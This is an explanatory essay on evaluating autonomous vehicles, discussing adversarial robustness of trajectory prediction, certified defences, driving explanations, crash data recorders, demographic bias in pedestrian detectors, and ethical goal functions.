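Many AI engineers regard evasion as a performance problem, according to a 2022 study by Grosse and colleagues that Fernández Llorca and co-authors cite. Conventional security flaws appear to be more common in practice than evasion attacks. A carmaker could reasonably question paying for an elaborate audit against attacks that hardly anyone has seen outside a laboratory.

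Fernández Llorca and co-authors accept that real incidents are scarce, and say this leaves the field without realistic threat models. But they also argue that evasion attacks are hard to defend against and hard to trace, so an attacker might go unpunished. The difficulty of tracing attacks makes a lack of reports weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that attacks are likely.

Their more practical argument is that an audit would start by measuring accuracy without an attacker. This measurement is useful whichever side is right, and auditors could add attacks later, but it would not tell them which attacks to add first. Grosse and colleagues have also rated how exposed various driving tasks are to attack and how severe the results could be, but according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), they did not carry out a complete threat analysis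 and risk assessment.

### Scoring a forecast

Trajectory prediction can fail without any attacker, and the usual scores can hide the failure. Researchers typically compare a forecast with the path a person actually took. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast position at step $t$, $y_t$ is the actual position and there are $T$ steps, the average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE) are:

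$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T\rVert$$

Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their endpoints. Because people may do several things, modern systems produce more than one forecast. A common method called Top-K scores only the best of them.

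Suppose a pedestrian walks along the pavement at one metre per second. In the table, the first number in each pair is how far she has walked along the street, and the second is how far she has moved towards the traffic, both in metres. A car will be at position (3, 3) after three seconds.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual path | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | | |
| Forecast A: she walks on | (1, 0.1) | (2, 0.1) | (3, 0.1) | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
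| Forecast B: she stops | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 m | 2 m |
| Forecast C: she enters the road | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | 2 m | 3 m |

The system scores 0.1 m on both measures because of forecast A. Forecast C predicts a collision but doesn't affect the score, although a planner that acted on it might brake hard unnecessarily. It would be more dangerous if she did walk into the road as in forecast C and the system had rated that forecast as very unlikely, yet the system would still get a perfect score.

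Fernández Llorca and co-authors discuss additional measures, such as how often forecasts contain collisions or leave the road. In their view, finding a single measure that captures all of this is an open problem. They also recommend scoring different kinds of interaction separately, because most recorded movement is simple and repetitive, so a good average can hide poor results in rare situations.

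### Bending the road

The paper's robustness section draws on two 2021 studies co-written by Alahi, its outside expert. In one, *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues tested whether systems that predict vehicle paths use the shape of the road. They took recorded scenes from Pittsburgh and Miami and added a single bend, a double bend or a series of ripples to the road ahead. The systems received two seconds of a vehicle's movement and had to predict the next three.

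The researchers slowed vehicles that were going too fast for the new bend. The maximum speed was $v = \sqrt{\mu g R}$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient (0.7), $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $R$ is the radius of the bend. For a radius of 20 metres, this gives about 42 km/h. They then searched for the alteration that put the most predicted points off the road.

| Prediction model | Scenes with an off-road forecast, original | Same, after alteration |
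|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Rule-based model | 0% | 0% |

The rule-based model follows the centre of the lane within the limits of how a vehicle can move. Its result shows that a vehicle could have stayed on the altered roads. Bahari and colleagues suspect that the learned models relied mainly on a vehicle's past movement, which in the original data usually indicates where it will go next.

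These are worst-case figures, so they do not mean that the models would fail on 60% to 80% of real roads. The researchers found similar places on maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico where LaneGCN failed, but these examples do not give a failure rate. Retraining LaneGCN on altered scenes cut its off-road rate from 66% to 46% without making it less accurate on the original scenes.

### Shifting a path by a few centimetres

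Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tested six systems that predict how pedestrians move around each other. They shifted one person's recorded positions, each by at most 20 cm, and searched for shifts that made the system predict a collision. They defined a collision as two people coming within 20 cm of each other.

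The systems predicted collisions in 7% to 16% of cases before the shifts and in 59% to 90% afterwards. Fernández Llorca and co-authors mention a shift of less than 5 cm, but this describes one illustrated case. The average shift ranged from 3 to 11 cm across the six systems and was below 5 cm for three of them.

The choice of shift mattered more than its size. For one system, random shifts averaging 20 cm raised the rate of predicted collisions from 7% to 18%, while carefully chosen shifts averaging 4 cm raised it to 88%. Saadatnejad and colleagues note that methods for locating people have an average error of more than 20 cm. Ordinary errors of that size would therefore probably do much less damage than a deliberate attack, though they could still make predictions worse.

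The experiment is better evidence of a weakness in the models than of a practical attack. The researchers edited recorded coordinates, whereas a real attacker would have to control a car's sensor readings of a person's position. The predicted collisions were also between pedestrians and involved no vehicle.

As a defence, smoothing the recorded path before forecasting lowered the collision rate from 88% to 62%, but the rate rose to 72% when the attack accounted for the smoothing. Retraining on shifted paths worked better. With shifts of at most 3 cm, it reduced the collision rate from 37% to 15%, while average displacement error rose from 0.57 to 0.60 m.

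### Defences with guarantees

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one, so researchers have started to look for guarantees. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024) applied randomized smoothing to pedestrian forecasts. The system adds random noise to the observed path many times, makes a forecast each time and combines the forecasts, for example by taking their median.

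The guarantee depends on the spread of the noise, $\sigma$, and the size of the attack, $R$. If the two are equal, the median forecast under attack must stay between roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original noisy forecasts. For example, if those percentiles place a pedestrian 0.2 m and 0.9 m from the kerb, no attack of size $R$ or smaller could move the median forecast outside that range. More noise gives tighter limits but less accurate forecasts.

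The limit applies to all the shifts combined. If an attacker moves each of nine observed positions by 4 cm, the combined shift is $\sqrt{9 \times 4^2} = 12$ cm, so a guarantee for 10 cm would not cover it. The guarantee also covers only one of several forecasts, the one closest to what the person did. Researchers can identify that forecast in recorded data, but it cannot be identified in advance on the road.

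In the more recent *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026), smoothing consistently reduced errors under attack with little or no loss of accuracy on normal data, although the best version depended on the model. The study measured performance and left guarantees to future work.

*TrajRS* (2026) addresses the problem with the best forecast more directly. It defines one guarantee that the best forecast stays within a chosen distance of the actual path, and another that all forecasts do. In the pedestrian example, with a limit of 1 m on average error, the system would meet the first condition but fail the second because of forecast C. However, a useful system could also fail the stricter condition. Someone at the kerb may either wait or cross, and the system should predict both, even though only one forecast can turn out to be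 close to what she does.

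## Explanations, crash records and fairness to road users

Attacks and altered roads can show that a driving model fails, but a passenger or crash investigator cannot learn from them why it acted as it did. Fernández Llorca and co-authors expect explanations to help engineers find faults, investigators reconstruct crashes and the public decide how far to trust a vehicle.

### Learning from a driving instructor

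Their main example is a London field study by Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*. In commentary driving, drivers say aloud what they see and intend to do. An advanced driving instructor did this in a car fitted with cameras, LiDAR and a microphone. The researchers analysed three hours of video, containing 87 stops and 60 lane changes.

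The instructor usually described what he had seen, then announced his plan, and made general remarks once the car was moving steadily. When there was a lot to see, he picked out what mattered most. He also made counterfactual remarks, for instance that going round a bus would have left him stuck behind another vehicle.

Omeiza and colleagues wrote software that imitates this style. They labelled video frames with the road users in each lane, the traffic light and the car's next action. They then trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees, each a series of simple tests) on these labels to predict whether the car was stopping, moving straight on or changing lane. To explain a prediction, the software follows a path through one tree, keeps the conditions that contributed most and turns them into English, such as "the light is not green, so the car stops". For a counterfactual, it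 finds a nearby branch that leads to a different action and reports what would have to change.

The forest was right in 75% of test frames. Twenty people with UK driving experience then rated the explanations for twelve four-second clips, three for each action. On average, 14 of the 20 rated the explanation of a stop as correct, but only about two did so for a lane change to the right. Fernández Llorca and co-authors report that the judges found stopping and moving clearer than lane changes. This summary omits that, among the counterfactual explanations, those for moving straight on scored lowest, with about seven of the 20 judges rating them correct.

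The researchers attribute the weak lane-change explanations mainly to a shortage of examples. Their data had 900 frames of moving straight on and 483 of changing lane to the right. In one clip, the forest mistook a lane change for moving straight on, so the software gave the green light as the reason. In another, the software explained a move to the left by a plan to move right afterwards. Buildings and other fixed objects mattered in that scene, but the labels did not include them.

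The software also estimates its own uncertainty with a measure called entropy:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of each action among the training frames that ended at the same point in the tree. $S$ is 0 if all those frames have the same action, and 0.47 if nine in ten are stops and the rest are moves. The odd explanation of the move to the left had an entropy of 0, which indicates the greatest possible certainty. Omeiza and colleagues say that explanations with lower entropy were slightly closer to the labelled reasons, but their figures show this only for stops and right lane changes, and show the reverse for the other two actions.

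### Plausible explanations and true ones

A more basic limit of the study is that a person drove the car. The forest learned which actions went with which scenes, and the judges assessed whether its sentences suited the clips. Neither step compared the sentences with how the driver chose what to do.

If a carmaker added this software to a neural network that drives, the software might attribute a stop to a red light when the network had reacted to the queue ahead. Judges would probably accept the explanation, because the clip shows a red light. Testers could check it by replaying the scene in simulation with a green light and the same queue. If the car still stopped, the red light was not needed to make it stop. The same check would suit a driving model that gives its own reasons in words, since a fluent reason may have had no influence on the steering or braking.

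Fernández Llorca and co-authors do not propose such a test, but they ask for robust causal explanations. They think that many current methods, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, have limited explanatory power. They add that researchers have no standard way to evaluate explanations, and that explanations may increase automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A false but convincing explanation would encourage more misplaced trust than no explanation.

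They also leave open what a vehicle should explain, to whom and when. An investigator needs more technical detail than a passenger. Explanations that affect safety have to arrive in time for someone to act, while those that only build understanding can wait until after the journey. They see no clear way for a regulator to set a minimum requirement until these points are agreed. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the research, found mostly work on automation levels 4 and 5 and little on levels 1 to 3. This is unfortunate because at the lower levels a person may have to act on the explanation.

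The hardest case is a situation that the vehicle misreads. If it cannot classify a kind of road user, any explanation will rest on the wrong classification. Fernández Llorca and co-authors want vehicles to detect and report when their own functions are uncertain. The zero-entropy lane change suggests that this will be difficult, since a system can be confident because its data left out what mattered.

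### What crash recorders leave out

After a crash, investigators depend on what the vehicle stored. A UN working party has proposed rules for two devices. An event such as an airbag going off triggers an event data recorder, which saves information about the vehicle's behaviour and the severity of the crash. A data storage system for automated driving is always on and records interactions between the driver and the system.

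Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The event data recorder could show the car's speed and braking, if the impact was hard enough to trigger it, and the storage system could show that the car was driving itself. But an investigator would still not know whether the perception system failed to detect her, the prediction system wrongly forecast that she would wait, or the planner braked too late, and each fault needs a different repair. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, attributes a 2018 crash involving an Uber test vehicle to a low-confidence detection of a pedestrian, a cause that speed and braking data alone could not reveal.

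Fernández Llorca and co-authors likewise doubt that the two devices store enough, particularly for collisions and near misses with pedestrians and cyclists. They note that the US National Transportation Safety Board called for better recorder requirements after a Tesla under partial automation hit a crash barrier in Mountain View, California, in 2018. Sensors produce too much data for storing all of it to be practical, so researchers have proposed recorders that keep only the most valuable data. More recording also raises legal and ethical questions, which may provoke resistance.

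Data is only part of the difficulty in investigating a crash. Police officers often stop after recording the scene, the damage, the interviews and any traffic violations. A safety investigator uses this record as background for building a chronology and a chain of causes, and has to find the probable cause but not prove it beyond reasonable doubt. With automated systems, the manufacturer may have to supply the data and help decode it, and may regard parts of the design as secret. Drivers may misunderstand what their car can do, or blame it for their own mistakes. Fernández Llorca and co-authors also expect investigations to take longer, and warn of a shortage of trained investigators.

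### Lessons from aviation

Aviation has used automation for about 110 years, and its investigators have long experience with digital systems. Fernández Llorca and co-authors attribute autopilot accidents to two main causes, problems with the human interface and failures of supervision. Their example of the first is the loss of an Air France A330 between Rio de Janeiro and Paris in 2009, and their example of the second is the crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali in 1995. They compare these accidents to road crashes in which drivers fell asleep or relied on the system to do more than its level of automation allowed.

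The parallel works best up to level 3 and is less useful for level 4 vehicles, whose passengers have nothing to supervise. Aviation also differs from driving. Airline pilots train on the systems they use, and specialists investigate major air accidents at length, while most road crashes get a police report. The method of investigation probably transfers better. Investigators should collect the facts before analysing them, and should look at the person, the machine and the environment together.

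### Monitoring vehicles in use

Investigators start work after something has gone wrong, but the EU's rules for automated driving systems also require in-service monitoring and reporting, which uses data from vehicles on the road to check that a system is still safe and to identify new risks. The AI Act includes a similar process, post-market monitoring, in which providers review experience with a system and decide whether to correct it. Fernández Llorca and co-authors consider the two well aligned.

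Monitoring could catch a weakness that no track test covered. However, a manufacturer that counts only total collisions may not notice that its system works well for most people but badly for a few. To detect this, it would need to know who was involved in the collisions and have enough cases from each group.

### Who appears in the training data

Some groups are scarce in the image collections used for autonomous driving. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people and 50,000 vehicles in six widely used collections for *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*. For people, five annotators recorded apparent age, sex and skin tone, whether the person was in a group, and how the person was travelling. The later review paper describes this as "over 140K protected attributes", but 140,000 is the total number of people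 and vehicles, each of which has several attributes.

Only about 1% of the people in the collections were children, ranging from 0.3% in a Beijing collection of mainly cyclists to 2.7% in KITTI, an older German collection. Wheelchair users never made up more than 0.1%, or roughly 60 among 90,000 people. People with darker skin made up 12% and 18% of the two collections recorded at least partly in the United States and were rare in the others.

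The labels are uncertain. All five annotators labelled the same 6% or so of the sample, and the researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, $\kappa = (P - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For age, $P$ was 94.7%, but $P_e$ was 90.9% because nearly everyone was an adult, so $\kappa$ was only 0.42. It was 0.49 for skin tone and 0.84 for means of transport. Tests that compare groups by skin tone or age therefore rely on somewhat uncertain group assignments.

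### Whom detectors miss

A detector may still work well for a group that is scarce in the data. Brandão tested 33 published pedestrian detectors on urban photographs with 589 labelled people. Twenty-seven of the detectors, including all of the best 24, missed children more often than adults. The average gap was about four percentage points. Most also missed women more often than men, but that difference was small and not statistically significant. Only about 40 of the labelled people (7%) were children, so the detectors' results agree partly because they were all tested on the same few children.

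A much larger test had the same result for age. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight deep-learning detectors on four sets of street images, with age labels for 19,524 adults and 591 children. They counted a person as found if the detector's box overlapped enough with the labelled box.

| Groups compared | First group missed | Second group missed | Gap in percentage points |
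|---|---|---|---|
| Adults and children | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |
| Men and women | 20.3% | 21.5% | 1.2 |
| Men and women at night | 33.2% | 36.6% | 3.4 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 30.2% | 29.7% | −0.4 |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often. The gap between men and women was negligible by day and became significant at night.

The evidence on skin tone conflicts. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, found precision between 4 and 10 percentage points lower for people with darker skin, and neither the time of day nor people being partly hidden explained the gap. In the later test, three of the eight detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. Both teams used images from the same American collection, but with different models and scores. Wilson and colleagues measured average precision, which also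 falls when a detector reports people who are not there, and they included strict versions that penalise badly fitting boxes. Their main validation set had only 100 people with darker skin, and they calculated that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 4,000, along with 12,000 people with lighter skin. The finding about children is therefore considerably firmer than any finding about skin tone.

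More images of children would probably help, but they may not close the gap in detection between children and adults. A child fills less of the image than an adult at the same distance, and Li and colleagues found that the people detectors missed tended to be small in the image. Children also run, bend down and play more than adults. A sharper camera or an additional sensor might help as much as a more balanced dataset.

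A detector with a smaller gap between adults and children can also be worse at detecting both. Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors in the larger test, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children. PRNet had a smaller gap but missed 45% of adults and 61% of children.

### From a missed detection to an injury

These figures are for single images, and a car takes many images of a pedestrian as it approaches. Say a detector misses a child in 44% of images and an adult in 24%, and the car takes five images of each. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the child in all five is 0.44⁵, or about 1.6%, and the chance of missing the adult is 0.24⁵, or about 0.08%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to less than two, but the child is now about 20 times as likely as the adult to go undetected. If whatever hides the child in one image also hides her in the next four, the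 chance of missing her in all five stays close to 44%. The real figure presumably falls between these two.

Late detection also matters, because a car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in half a second. Recognising a child half a second later than an adult can determine whether the car stops in time. However, many autonomous vehicles also use LiDAR, which the camera tests leave out. Brandão makes this point and the one about repeated images, and adds that his photographs did not come from driving.

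A detection gap is a good reason to test the whole vehicle with children, but researchers cannot estimate the number of injuries from it alone. They would also need to know how often each group encounters these vehicles, at what speeds, and what the other sensors and the planner do after a missed detection.

### When one group's risk rises

Even a reliable injury estimate would not settle the ethical question of whether gains for most people can justify a loss for some. In a 2020 report for the European Commission, which Fernández Llorca and co-authors cite, an expert group said that deployment would be unethical if any group of road users faced a higher risk than before, even if the overall risk fell.

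Take an imaginary city that replaces many human drivers with autonomous vehicles, while everyone travels as much as before:

| Road users | Injuries per year before | Injuries per year after |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 600 | 350 |
| Adult pedestrians | 250 | 180 |
| Cyclists | 100 | 80 |
| Children on foot | 50 | 65 |
| Total | 1,000 | 675 |

There are 325 fewer injuries overall, but the risk to children on foot has risen by 30%, so the principle rules out the deployment. One objection is that withdrawing the vehicles would prevent 15 injuries to children but allow 340 more to other people. A defender could answer that the city could preserve most of the benefit by requiring lower speeds near schools or keeping the vehicles off certain streets until detection improves. The principle is more persuasive as a reason to fix a deployment than as a reason to end it.

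The result of a fairness check also depends on how finely an authority divides people into groups. If it makes 20 independent comparisons between groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With small groups, the check can miss real differences. One million encounters with wheelchair users and no collisions would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true collision rate is below about three per million. If human drivers hit wheelchair users once in every million encounters, the vehicles could be nearly three times as dangerous and still have no recorded collisions.

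### Ethical goal functions

The group principle limits the outcome of a deployment but does not specify what a vehicle should do at a given moment. Traffic law often leaves that to judgement, with terms such as "due care", and nobody can write a rule for every situation. Learning good conduct from examples is also difficult. According to Fernández Llorca and co-authors, developers would need enough good examples, and would have to derive the ethical principles behind them and justify the resulting decisions.

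They discuss an alternative called an ethical goal function, a publicly agreed set of priorities that a vehicle uses to compare possible actions. One of their examples is whether a vehicle may mount the pavement, in what circumstances and how. They give no numbers, but a simple version could assign each action a cost:

$$C = w_h p + w_d d + w_r r$$

Here $p$ is the chance of injuring someone, $d$ is the delay caused to others in seconds, and $r$ is 1 if the action breaks a traffic rule and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_h$, $w_d$ and $w_r$ determine how much each one counts. Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind the vehicle, and legislators have set the weights at 1,000,000, 1 and 20.

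| Action | Chance of injury | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the road | 0 | 60 s | 60 |
| Mount an empty pavement | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 s | 26 |
| Mount a pavement with people nearby | 1 in 10,000 | 5 s | 125 |

The vehicle mounts an empty pavement but waits if people are nearby. If the legislators tripled the weight on delay, the penalty would be 180 for waiting and 135 for mounting the pavement near people, so the vehicle would mount the pavement even with people nearby.

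Whoever sets the weights therefore makes the moral decision. Fernández Llorca and co-authors want society to help agree the function and legislators to enact it. That is more accountable than leaving the choice to a carmaker's engineers, but a majority may still choose weights that suit drivers better than pedestrians. Fernández Llorca and co-authors criticise earlier attempts to encode moral decisions for perpetuating bias and discrimination, and a public process could repeat that mistake unless it also had a fixed limit, such as the rule that no group's risk may rise. Nick Reed, who worked on the paper's fairness section, co-wrote the 2020 report and the 2021 article that the paper cites for goal functions.

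Compliance is harder to establish. Proponents say developers could demonstrate how a vehicle optimised against the function, which would help with liability claims and let regulators monitor and adjust its behaviour. But a vehicle can follow the function and still injure someone, because the function relies on the vehicle's own estimate of the chance of injury. If the vehicle fails to detect a child on the pavement, it treats the pavement as empty, and mounting it appears to be the right choice. To check that decision, an authority would need a record of what the vehicle detected and what risk it calculated, and the proposed event data recorders and storage systems do not clearly provide either.
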